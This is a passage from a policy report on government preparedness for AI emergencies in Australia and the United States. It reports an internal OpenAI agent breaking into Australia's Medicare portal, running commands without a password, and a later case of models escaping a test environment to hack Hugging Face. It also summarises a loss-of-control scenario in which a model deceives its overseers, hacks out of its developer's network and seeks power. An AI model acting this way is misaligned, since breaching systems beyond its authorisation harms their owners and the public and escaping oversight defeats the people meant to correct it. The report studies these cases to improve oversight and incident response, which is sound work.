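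The third is the lack of clear authority to respond. Officials might want to restrict access to a model, change its settings, pause a service, return to an earlier version or isolate the systems it has reached. Each step could break something that a hospital or bank relies on. Grundy and Sadler want the government to decide in advance who can authorise each step and to work out its side effects.

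Good Ancestors proposes adding AI incidents as a category in the Australian Government Crisis Management Framework and writing a dedicated plan for them. The National Emergency Management Agency would rehearse the plan in its regular exercises, including scenarios in which one AI failure disrupts several sectors. The foreign affairs and defence departments would extend their crisis channels to cover AI, especially with the United States. Most of this would require little beyond officials' time. Because these steps alone would not give ministers any new power over companies, Good Ancestors also wants to change the law on critical infrastructure.

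### What the SOCI Act covers

The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (SOCI) covers essential services such as energy, water, banking and hospitals. Companies that run them may have to disclose who owns and controls their assets, keep a risk management programme, and report cyber attacks, within 12 hours if the impact is significant. In a serious incident, section 35AQ lets the government direct a company to take a particular action, but only if the company is unwilling or unable to respond properly.

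Under section 12F, the Act covers a data centre only if it "wholly or primarily" serves governments or other critical infrastructure and its work involves "business-critical data", such as personal records. In December 2025, Good Ancestors' *Extending SOCI Act Coverage to AI Infrastructure*, a submission to an independent review of the Act, explained why many AI data centres would fail this test. The test suited data centres that rented storage to customers such as banks. A centre that trains a general-purpose model may have no bank among its direct customers, even if every bank in the country later uses the model. It may also hold little except the model's weights, which probably don't count as business-critical data.

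The submission's main example is the A$7 billion campus that OpenAI and the Australian company NEXTDC plan to build in Sydney. NEXTDC's chief executive called it "nation-building digital infrastructure", but Good Ancestors thinks the Act would probably not cover it. The companies might choose to comply anyway.

Good Ancestors then imagines two emergencies. In one, saboteurs disable the cooling at a Tasmanian data centre in midsummer. The AI model running there goes offline, and hospital diagnostic tools and banks' fraud checks stop working. In the other, a foreign actor rents chips in Sydney, trains a model for hacking and uses it to attack Australian banks. Intelligence officials trace the attacks to the data centre, but its operator hardly knows who its customers are. The government could not direct the data centre under section 35AQ in either case.

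A direction would be far more useful in Sydney than in Tasmania, where it couldn't restore cooling to the servers and the owner should already have planned for sabotage. Even in Sydney, someone would first have to identify the customer. SOCI's register mainly records who owns and controls an asset, so the government would probably also need to require operators to record who rents their chips.

The charity recommends that Parliament treat data centres that train or run widely used general-purpose models as critical infrastructure, whoever their customers are. The threshold could depend on the size of the model, the computing power used or the consequences of a failure. Britain and Singapore took similar steps in 2024. The charity also recommends that the government create a way to bring the models themselves under the Act, so that duties fall on developers, because a data centre's owner can't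 see most of what a model does.

New duties might put off investors, whom the government is courting. Between 2023 and 2025, companies announced plans for Australian data centres worth more than A$100 billion. A risk programme and a reporting line would add little to the cost of a A$7 billion campus, but they could burden a small operator more, so it matters where the threshold for these duties is set.

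### The Medicare breach of June 2026

An OpenAI agent broke into Services Australia's online portal for statistics on medical services between about four and five in the morning on Friday 19 June 2026. Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another public body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test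 file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, but took another four weeks to tell Australia. Their email reached Services Australia's address for security tips from the public at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September. Agency staff found it during a daily check on Friday afternoon, began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday.

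The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the government's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived and 92 days after the breach itself. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 29 to tell Australia. The remaining nine days were a delay within the government.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. Hollingworth (2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*) reported that he described it in a speech at the United Nations and that it might have affected three other government systems. Albanese had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure, which he said had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). SBS News (2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*)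 quoted him saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company said that its models had exceeded their authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and that it should have responded better.

### Would the proposals have changed the outcome?

No crisis plan would have stopped the agent on 19 June, because neither OpenAI nor the government knew it was there. The proposals could only have changed what happened afterwards.

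**A separate AI category** would have made little difference to who was in charge. The cyber plan already applied because an intruder had read files on a government server and created one. The problem was that staff handled the email as a routine report of a software flaw. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later led an inquiry into the government's handling of the breach. The department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the existing processes work well for malicious attacks but are "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents". Officials were unsure how new this incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early. A rule that any report of an AI agent acting without permission must reach the cyber coordinator the same day could have saved about a week. The rule could go in an AI plan,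 but a line in the cyber plan would also work.

**Relationships and exercises** would have helped most. OpenAI's staff wrote to a public inbox. If they had had a named official's telephone number, that official would have heard the news within hours. An exercise that began with a developer's email in the middle of the night would probably have exposed the inbox's weakness long before June. A good contact might also have prompted OpenAI to call in August, but that is a guess, because the company already knew that it had broken into a government website and still waited.

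**Agreed response options.** Restricting or pausing the model would have achieved nothing by September. The agent's run had ended long before, and the model was internal, so there was no public service to suspend. The most useful response was to repair the server, which Services Australia could do on its own authority.

**Computing providers under SOCI.** This change would almost certainly not have helped, because the agent presumably ran on servers abroad and SOCI covers assets in Australia. The Act also requires operators to report attacks on their own systems, whereas this attack came from a developer's system and hit someone else's. If the agent had been running at the planned Sydney campus, the government could have directed the operator to stop it, but only if someone had noticed it while it was still running.

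**Models under SOCI.** A legal duty on developers to report could have reduced the delay the most. If the Act's 12-hour deadline had applied from the moment OpenAI's staff understood what they had found, the government would have known by mid-August. The duty would have to cover models that a company uses only internally, and harm those models do to outsiders. Good Ancestors' proposal instead covers models that the country depends on. A reporting duty also cannot shorten the weeks before the developer itself knows.

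The breach might not have happened at all if OpenAI had kept tighter control of its agents during training, or if Services Australia had found and fixed the flaw in its portal first. The second measure was entirely within the government's control. The delay did little harm because the agent took little, but an agent that had copied patients' records or left itself a way back in would have had a 12-week head start.

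### The government before and after the breach

Much of what the government did before June came before Grundy and Sadler's article, so it was not a response to it. The National AI Plan was already two months old when they wrote, and their proposal was partly advice on how to carry it out. In the plan's chapter *Keep Australians safe*, ministers said that AI was likely to worsen existing national security risks and create unknown ones. The government had also decided by then to set up an AI Safety Institute, which sits in the industry department.

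The article did not obviously change government policy. In an April 2026 reply to a Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) said it would deal with AI risks by building on existing legal frameworks. The following month, officials advised departments to address the cyber risks of frontier AI by replacing or isolating old systems, modernising the rest and preparing for incidents, according to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*. A month later, the agent got into the Medicare portal.

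After Albanese disclosed the breach, the government moved much faster. By the end of September it had commissioned the rapid review, and CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that departments were urgently checking the security of outdated computer systems. On 10 November Albanese published the review's 18 recommendations and said the government accepted them all. The government at first withheld the report itself, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, but it has since published the report.

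Ministers also announced a new AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach mandatory safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to quickly report cyber incidents to the government. The AI Safety Institute, which is about a year old, would carry out the checks. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified people would come from.

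Much of the rest is still under consideration. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, including for misaligned behaviour by AI systems. Another suggestion is to protect companies that report incidents and near misses, modelled on existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how the government can use what a company tells it about a cyber attack. The government is also considering whether to make developers maintain security controls at every stage of development. Of all the proposed measures, this one comes closest to preventing a repeat, because the agent escaped proper control while OpenAI was still training and testing its models.

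The reviewers also suggested making it a criminal offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks they are too rich for fines to matter. But a company that fears prosecution has a reason not to report harm, so the government would have to design any new offence carefully to avoid weakening the protections for reporting. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the proposed laws would have covered it.

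The breach was the stated reason for the review and the stocktake, and ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) also described the regulator as a response to it. The breach's role in the legislation is less clear. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 as part of national AI standards that were already on the way, though Information Age wrote that the incident had given ministers "more fuel". In September, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) said the new laws might also bring stricter oversight of data centres. That would be close to what Good Ancestors wants from SOCI, but it is not a commitment to amend the Act.

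Several of the review's findings resemble the February article. PM&C recommends closer ties with frontier developers, including staff secondments, which addresses the second of the three gaps. It also wants the government to encourage those companies to do research and training in Australia, which would give officials more leverage over them. The resemblance suggests that Grundy and Sadler diagnosed the problem well, but it is not evidence that the reviewers were following their advice, since anyone who read the September emails would have noticed that OpenAI did not know whom to call.

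### The case against a separate plan

Many emergency planners distrust plans written for a single cause. A hospital that loses power needs the same generator whether a storm, a saboteur or an AI agent cut the supply. On this "all-hazards" view, AI can contribute to almost any emergency, and the minister responsible for each hazard should allow for it. A separate AI category could make matters worse by causing disputes over who leads when AI has helped to cause an epidemic. The British Covid-19 Inquiry criticised this kind of confusion.

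Officials can also argue that the cyber arrangements are good and getting better. The May advice treated frontier AI largely as something that makes old weaknesses more dangerous. Australia has dealt with much larger losses of health data than the one in June, including one in a 2024 attack on MediSecure, an electronic prescriptions company. The National Office of Cyber Security's *MediSecure Evaluation Report* reviewed the response with state governments and the health industry, and the office then worked with them on better arrangements. After the OpenAI breach, Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that the rapid review showed the country had "really good cybersecurity protections in place". His claim is hard to reconcile with an email that lay unread for a day and a half, but the agency confirmed the flaw within five days of receiving the email.

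In an earlier submission to Home Affairs, Good Ancestors listed "backsliding on all-hazards thinking" among the problems that needed reform. Its call for an AI crisis plan is compatible with that view because the AGCMF covers all hazards by listing them, so an emergency that matches no entry has no obvious leader. The prime minister could choose a lead minister on the day, but that minister would start without contacts, a plan or any practice. Global Shield Australia, another civil-society group, has also warned Home Affairs that AI could "potentially break" existing governance arrangements.

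The rapid review supports both sides. It predicts that AI will change the likelihood and severity of many kinds of hazard, and it recommends that the lead agency for each hazard reassess its plans, which is the all-hazards approach. But it also found that a process built for malicious hackers had coped poorly with an AI agent that nobody had told to attack, even though the incident clearly fitted the cyber definition. The process would presumably cope worse with an incident that fitted the definition badly.

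The practical disagreement is smaller than the labels suggest. Most of what Grundy and Sadler want could go into a short annex for whichever minister is in charge, with the developers' emergency numbers, a technical adviser from the AI Safety Institute, and a list of what the government can ask a company to switch off and who may ask. They describe their plan partly as support for the National Coordination Mechanism, which already works across hazards. With the annex in place, the framework would need only one new entry, naming a default minister for AI emergencies that no other minister is responsible for.

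## United States: proposals for federal contingency planning

Most frontier developers are American, so the US government can reach their offices, staff and servers in ways that Canada, Britain and Australia can't. Two civil-society plans cover how it would use that advantage in an emergency. Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, and three colleagues wrote one in July 2024, under President Biden. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the other in November 2025, under President Trump.

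Wasil had raised the underlying question a month before his paper, in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required agencies to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, and Wasil asked what the government should do when a model failed one. If the energy department found that a new system could help people design weapons of mass destruction, he expected the response to be "reactive and rushed", because nobody had planned one.

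### Three scenarios from 2024

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) used a simplified form of scenario analysis, a method military and business planners have long used to think about uncertain futures. For each threat, they wrote a plausible scenario, listed ways the government might detect the threat and respond, and looked for gaps. They did not estimate how likely the scenarios were. They based them on five stated assumptions, including that AI could greatly speed up AI research and that developers might be unable to control the goals of AI agents. They acknowledged that some of the threats would be considerably less likely if all five assumptions were false.

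Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario begins with a model that makes its developer's research two to three times faster, followed by one that makes it ten times faster. Tests show that the second model is close to being able to deceive its overseers and hack its way out of the company's network. The safety team asks for a pause, but the company's leaders refuse because a less careful rival might get there first. Within days or months the model surpasses the best human scientists, and by then earlier versions of it have designed most of the safeguards. Eventually it tries to take power. Wasil and colleagues thought this particular ending quite unlikely and included it only as an illustration.

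Because so few measures would work at that point, they focused on detecting the acceleration early. They proposed that, within 48 hours of the first clear warning, the government should halt development of the model, secure its weights and convene AI and national security experts. They expected the government to then nationalise this kind of research and explore an agreement with China.

In the second story, a developer has decided to pause when an insider helps a foreign state steal the model's weights. The thieves then use the model to build stronger ones without adequate safeguards. In the third, a company publishes the weights of a model that can help people make biological weapons, trusting its safeguards to block such requests. A few months later, somebody finds a cheap way around them.

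Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have leaked or been published, so nearly all useful precautions have to come before then. Wasil and colleagues suggested keeping the most powerful models in a secure data centre with no outside connection. They also suggested that developers might have to show that the risks were acceptable before publishing such a model's weights.

Wasil first posted *AI Emergency Preparedness* on 3 July 2024 and revised it on 27 July, with all three scenarios: loss of control, theft, and a company deliberately giving away a dangerous model. The version for an AI conference in Philadelphia in February 2025 left out the third, which calls for rules on publication more than for better security.

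### How a warning gets lost

Wasil and colleagues found gaps at three points, the first of which was detection. Biden's order required developers to report the results of safety tests, but a company had no duty to tell anyone if an engineer noticed a dangerous ability by chance during training.

A warning that reached the government could still fail to prompt action. A junior official might not know whom to call, and a senior one might not see why a model that was good at AI research threatened national security, since such an advance sounds like good news. Even if the warning reached the right official, there might be no plan to carry out. The *National Preparedness Report*, the federal emergency agency's review of the country's readiness, did not cover AI risks.

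Most of the paper's recommendations address one of these gaps:

- Officials would interview researchers at the three to five leading developers regularly, perhaps every month.
- Government inspectors would work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants.
- A hotline would have staff who could recognise an AI emergency and pass the report on.
- A new office would forecast dangerous capabilities, write the plans and alert the president. Its model was the White House pandemic office that Congress created after Covid-19.
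- The plans would include triggers, flowcharts and the phone numbers of officials, developers and computing providers. Regular drills would test them.

The interviews seem to offer the most benefit for the effort. OpenAI's staff waited four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. A routine conversation between an employee and an American official in that time might have revealed the breach, if the employee had been willing to talk and their employer had let them. Inspectors would learn more, but they would need security clearances, technical skill and a legal right to be in the building.

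The 48-hour response is much less developed. Wasil and colleagues did not say which law would let the president halt a private company's research, and they left the powers needed for a swift shutdown to future work. Their work also built partly on Biden's order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025, ending its reporting requirements.

### The CNAS plan

Egan, Michaels and Withers wrote *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) for an administration that distrusts regulation. They started from Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and looked for gaps in it. They think the government needs to know what is coming, change policy quickly and contain incidents.

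The proposals would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in charge of coordinating work on AI risk across the government, while other agencies kept their own specialities. CAISI is the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the commerce department. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed and reorganised in June 2025.

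One reason to give a testing body this job is that some tests need classified knowledge that companies don't have, such as knowledge of nuclear weapons. Another is that cheaper, foreign and openly available models usually soon catch up with the best American model, so testing the leading models gives early notice of what criminals may be able to use.

General American whistleblower protections mostly cover employees who report illegal conduct such as fraud, but a company can build a dangerous model without breaking any law. Egan and colleagues want Congress to close this gap. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jay Obernolte would protect people who report a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill had not moved beyond committee by November 2025.

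**Compulsory testing as a fallback.** Developers share models with CAISI voluntarily. Egan and colleagues want the White House science office to prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary sharing stops working, and they give good reasons to think it might. Lawyers reportedly advised one developer not to help the government test for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results could expose it to liability and regulation. Anthropic drew criticism for disclosing worrying behaviour in one of its models, although later tests found similar behaviour in competitors' models. Such criticism can discourage companies from disclosing what they find.

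They don't define what would count as failure, though, so officials can always give the voluntary system another few months. Two possible triggers are a leading developer refusing access to a model, or a company taking more than a week to report a serious incident. OpenAI would have met the second condition in August.

The science office and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, would jointly lead a permanent group on AI. Egan and colleagues cite as a precedent the Cyber Response Group, set up in 2016, which meets regularly and can create a special team for a major attack, as it did for the SolarWinds breach of 2020. The AI group would report to Congress every quarter and write a playbook for each main risk, listing the powers available and who must approve their use.

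The main argument for writing playbooks early is that AI advances faster than the government usually makes policy. An ordinary federal regulation can take two or three years. Officials spent 180 days producing the AI Action Plan, and in that time the length of the software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled.

CNAS wants AI companies to help CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, rewrite its response manuals and to join regular exercises. CISA had already held two exercises on AI in 2024. The first included the FBI, the National Security Agency, Microsoft, OpenAI and observers from four allied countries.

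A full-time AI Security Review Board would investigate serious incidents and could compel companies to give evidence. An earlier board for cyber attacks lacked that power. Its members worked part-time and completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed them in early 2025. Its report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's systems still bluntly criticized the company's "avoidable errors", so the model seems worth reviving with stronger powers.

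Both plans include drills, written procedures and protection for whistleblowers. They differ most in how far the government would go before anything went wrong. Wasil and colleagues would place inspectors inside companies and might restrict publication of the most dangerous models, whereas CNAS would prepare compulsory measures but use them only when officials needed them.

### What the president could order

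An employee of an AI developer might tell CAISI that a new model is behaving like the one in Wasil's loss-of-control story and that executives won't stop the training run. A playbook for this situation would have to specify which government power to use. Egan and colleagues list several existing powers, but none is an obvious fit.

Declaring a national emergency lets the president use more than 130 powers in other laws. Presidents most often use those in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which applies only if the threat comes at least in substantial part from abroad. The act would probably cover a threat from a stolen model held by a foreign state, but probably not one from an American company's own experiment.

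The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from industry. Officials might be able to use it to get the test results, but it is not clear that it would let them stop the run. The act's main powers had also lapsed on 30 September 2025. CISA can protect civilian agencies by making them disconnect a system within hours, but it has no such authority over a private developer's research.

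The June 2026 export order to Anthropic showed that the commerce department has another way to intervene. A similar ban on foreign nationals could disrupt a laboratory with many foreign researchers, but its American researchers could continue training the model.

So on that Friday night, the White House would most likely call the company and ask it to stop. The company might well agree. Writing a contingency plan in advance would at least show Congress that the president may only be able to ask, and give it time to decide whether that is enough.

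### Readiness or early regulation

Egan and colleagues prefer preparation to early regulation because early rules must rely on predictions. Their example is the 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders and others called for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. If governments had followed it, they argue, the United States would have given up major advances because of fears that were still speculative, while China would have faced no such limit. Preparation avoids most of that loss, and it is also meant to prevent a panic. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody, yet the government approved no new reactors for more than 30 years. A country that handled its first serious AI accident competently might be less likely to overreact.

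Their other evidence is weaker. They blame regulation for part of Europe's decline in AI, while conceding that it is not the only cause, and note that European organisations contributed to just under a fifth of notable models in 2021 but only 5.2% in 2024. The EU's AI Act can't explain much of that fall, because it came into force in August 2024. Their history of aviation also weakens the case against regulation. Early airline leaders asked for federal safety rules because passengers didn't trust aeroplanes, and the industry grew enormously under those rules.

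One answer to CNAS is that some rules impose little enough burden to adopt now. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that policy action is already justified in several areas, including transparency, technology for verifying agreements and society's ability to recover from AI disruption. A transparency rule, for example, wouldn't stop anyone from training a model. The recommendations also take competition into account, since they aim to extend the American lead over China.

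The 2024 scenarios suggest a more serious objection: a fallback that waits for evidence of failure would come too late if model weights were stolen or published. Readiness works when the government can still act after the warning, as it can with a misbehaving agent or a flaw in a bank's software. But Egan and colleagues themselves say that recovering a model capable of catastrophic cyber attacks would be "virtually impossible" once someone had released it.

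Even if the fallback plan contained such a rule, ready to use, it wouldn't protect anything until someone brought it into force. It would make more sense to require strong security for the few most capable models now and wait for better evidence on the rest.

### The case for civil defence

Both plans are about federal agencies and AI companies. George Franco, a retired Special Forces officer, focuses instead on households, firms and local bodies in *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He thinks the most pressing danger is a devastating cyber attack carried out with AI, and he wants these groups to be able to cope with one.

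Franco argues that a large cyber attack could hit many regions at once, leaving each community to look after itself for a while. After a hurricane, by contrast, rescue crews and supplies come from states that the storm missed. He thinks the United States can learn from Sweden and Taiwan, which have gone further in preparing civilians for disasters and war.

Households would keep food, water, medicine and cash at home, and the government would encourage them to buy generators, solar panels and batteries. Volunteers and neighbourhood groups would learn first aid and search and rescue. Towns would build up local stocks of fuel and medicine, and hospitals would practise handling mass casualties while their computers were impaired.

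Firms would need ways of working without the internet. In 2021, criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline and interrupted fuel supplies to the East Coast. Franco suspects that the company had not planned properly for shutting down and restarting by hand. He recommends the military practice of giving every essential system three backups. An electricity company might have its usual network, a second network, radios and finally a messenger with written instructions.

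Much of this would also be useful after an ordinary storm or power cut, so its value doesn't depend on any forecast about AI. It would have helped in the hospital attack imagined for Britain, where powers over AI companies achieved little against an attacker running a private copy of a model. But Franco doesn't estimate the costs or say who should pay. A family in a rented flat can store water but can't install a solar roof, so incentives for home equipment would mostly reach homeowners.

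Besides resilience, he wants background checks and psychological screening for people who work with the most dangerous models, and two-person approval for some sensitive tasks. These measures are much stricter than anything in the CNAS plan, and would affect many cybersecurity staff if capable models became common.

### What Washington has done

CNAS proposed an annual budget of $59.2 million for CAISI. This would cover 100 staff ($34.2 million), computing ($5 million), and contracts, grants, events and travel ($20 million). The total is about 0.05 per cent of private American investment in AI in 2024. Britain's institute was due to receive $88 million for 2026.

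The Institute for Progress, another think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and thinks it needs at least $84 million to carry out all the readiness tasks in the AI Action Plan. The two estimates cover different tasks, but by either one CAISI has about a quarter or less of the money it needs. Low pay makes the shortage worse. The highest salary for an evaluation post in NIST's 2025 budget request was $164,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares for similar work.

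The AI Action Plan had already made CAISI responsible for testing frontier models for national security risks. ValueTheMarkets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as voluntary participants. But Congress has not established the centre in law, and the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* notes this as a weakness. The institute is close to the Trump administration, so the complaint doesn't come only from advocates of regulation. Without a statute, a president can reorganise the centre fairly easily, as happened in 2025.

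CAISI also has no clear role in an emergency. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger version, "CAISI+", that would coordinate in emergencies as well as assess models. The paper recommends starting early on the parts that take years to build, such as highly secure computing.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that asks developers to voluntarily give the government 30 days to review a frontier model before deployment. According to Small Wars Journal, the order created a process for identifying the most capable models and put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse that coordinates finding and fixing software flaws. The order also makes it policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries.

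A national security memorandum followed the same week. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported that the memorandum told agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries. This instruction is the closest federal counterpart to Wasil's advice on protecting weights, but the memorandum's main aim was faster adoption of AI. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reported that agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so they could quickly bring in models from several suppliers.

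In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Egan and a colleague responded with a commentary for CNAS, *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot*.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump calls AI "super intelligence", so the name doesn't mean the group deals only with systems far beyond human ability. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the task force would coordinate federal work on AI, keep the country in the lead and protect Americans' interests. It would also consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. A week earlier, Trump had said that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect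 police itself.

The members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Clayton's wider role covers domestic technology and economic policy, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

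The force partly matches the working group that CNAS wanted. It brings several departments together and has direct access to the president. Wasil thought such access was one of several features of the pandemic office that were relevant to AI emergencies. Clayton can also see intelligence about foreign AI projects. But CNAS wanted a group that dealt only with national security, because coordinating the adoption of AI needs different expertise. None of the members named in these reports runs an emergency agency, and the tasks reported at the launch did not include contingency planning.

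The federal government still seems to have no contingency plan for AI emergencies. The Future Society, a non-profit that works with officials on such emergencies, says that "no federal plan governs what happens" when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. It adds that state and European reporting laws don't set out a response. Some agencies have arrangements for their own fields. A Treasury office coordinates responses to incidents in the financial sector, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*. This would help if an AI agent attacked a bank, but not if a laboratory lost control of an AI agent.

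### Has either plan influenced the government?

Neither plan has had a demonstrable effect on policy, and in several cases the government acted before the relevant plan was published. CISA held its first AI exercise in June 2024, the month before Wasil's paper appeared. Four months before the CNAS report, the AI Action Plan gave CAISI its testing role, ordered new response manuals and proposed a centre for sharing information about AI threats. Egan and colleagues largely advised the government on how to finish work it had already announced.

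Trump created the Super Intelligence Force 11 months after their report, which may have influenced him. But he had also recently met AI executives, and a summer of incidents would have pushed any government towards better coordination. An amendment filed in June with the House Rules Committee (2026) also resembles Wasil's advice. It calls for an assessment of a secure, government-led project to develop AGI, including the project's contingency and emergency response plans. But many people have proposed such a project, and the amendment doesn't credit him.

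### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to prevent an AI emergency rather than plan for one. In September 2026, they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, Newsweek reported.

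The bill conflicts with the CNAS approach, in which development continues while the government prepares. Its supporters can argue that nobody can prepare for a system that outwits the people carrying out the plan. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The precursor traits are hard to define, as is the list of restricted skills in ControlAI's British draft. A list that is too broad would cover useful products, but a developer could reach superintelligence before breaking the law if the list were too narrow.

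An American ban would have far more effect than a British one because most of the leading companies would have to obey it. It would not bind Chinese developers or affect models that criminals have already downloaded, so the government would still need most of the CNAS plan.

Casar has since made a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI, which is how Wasil's loss-of-control scenario begins. The 2024 plan assumed that officials had the legal power to stop a training run. The ban could give them that power, but they would still need someone inside the company to tell them that a run had started.

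## Reporting AI incidents to government: a proposed national security regime

A government can respond to an AI emergency only if it knows about it, and most governments still rely on developers to report emergencies voluntarily. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposed a US law that would require developers to report incidents. Alejandro Ortega wrote the paper in March 2025 at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo might gain business from such a law, because developers would need a lot of testing to comply.

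Ortega put frontier AI in the same class as nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, because in each the worst accident or attack could kill thousands of people within months. For AI this was a forecast, as he conceded that the public models of early 2025 did not seem very dangerous. He based the forecast partly on OpenAI having raised its own risk ratings from low to medium within months. It has held up fairly well for cyber attacks. In August 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work on its Astra model, which had crossed a critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated attacks by itself.

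### The national security case

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the public model poses no unacceptable threat. The idea comes from the safety cases that engineers write for hazardous equipment. The developer would make a broad claim, for example that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat, and support it with narrower ones, such as that the model can't help a technically skilled person without cyber training to find and exploit software flaws. Test results would support the narrower claims, perhaps from a trial in which novices attempt the task with and without the model.

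An incident is then "any event which weakens a claim made in" the case. Suppose a developer has claimed that its model can't help such a person intercept the communications of critical infrastructure, and then finds the model giving someone instructions for doing this at an electricity substation. The developer must report it even if the attack fails.

A test of actual harm would miss that event, but Ortega shows that other industries report incidents even when no harm occurs. In 2024 a nuclear plant in Connecticut told its regulator that its secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown. American laboratories report the escape of a genetically engineered organism even if nobody comes close to falling ill, and airlines report a fire in flight even if the aircraft lands safely.

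The OECD's definition also covers near misses, because it includes events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Ortega objects that this is hard to apply in practice. If an engineer on night duty learns that someone plans to use the model in an attack on a water treatment plant, and no water expert is on call, the engineer may not know whether serious harm is plausible. Under Ortega's definition, the engineer checks the event against a list of claims that colleagues have already written.

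### Too many reports, or too few claims

That check works best when the claims are about what a model can't do. As models improve, developers have to claim instead that their safeguards will stop people from using dangerous abilities. Every new jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past the safeguards, arguably weakens such a claim, and people find jailbreaks all the time. Ortega doesn't say how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. A cautious legal department would report everything, and the call about the substation could wait behind reports of a hundred jailbreaks that nobody had used for harm.

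Developers would also have a reason to claim as little as possible, since fewer claims mean fewer incidents. To address this, Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and require broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Broad claims would cover more incidents, but they would bring back much of the vagueness that he dislikes in the OECD definition, because the engineer would have to judge what is "unacceptable". Companies might also see review before release as the first step towards licensing.

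The proposal covers only models that the public can use. Ortega notes that developers could also write cases for internal models, but he doesn't require it, and he leaves models with openly published weights to later research. Leaving out internal models has turned out to be a serious omission, because the agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was internal, so OpenAI would not have had to report the break-in to the agency.

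### From the first call to new rules

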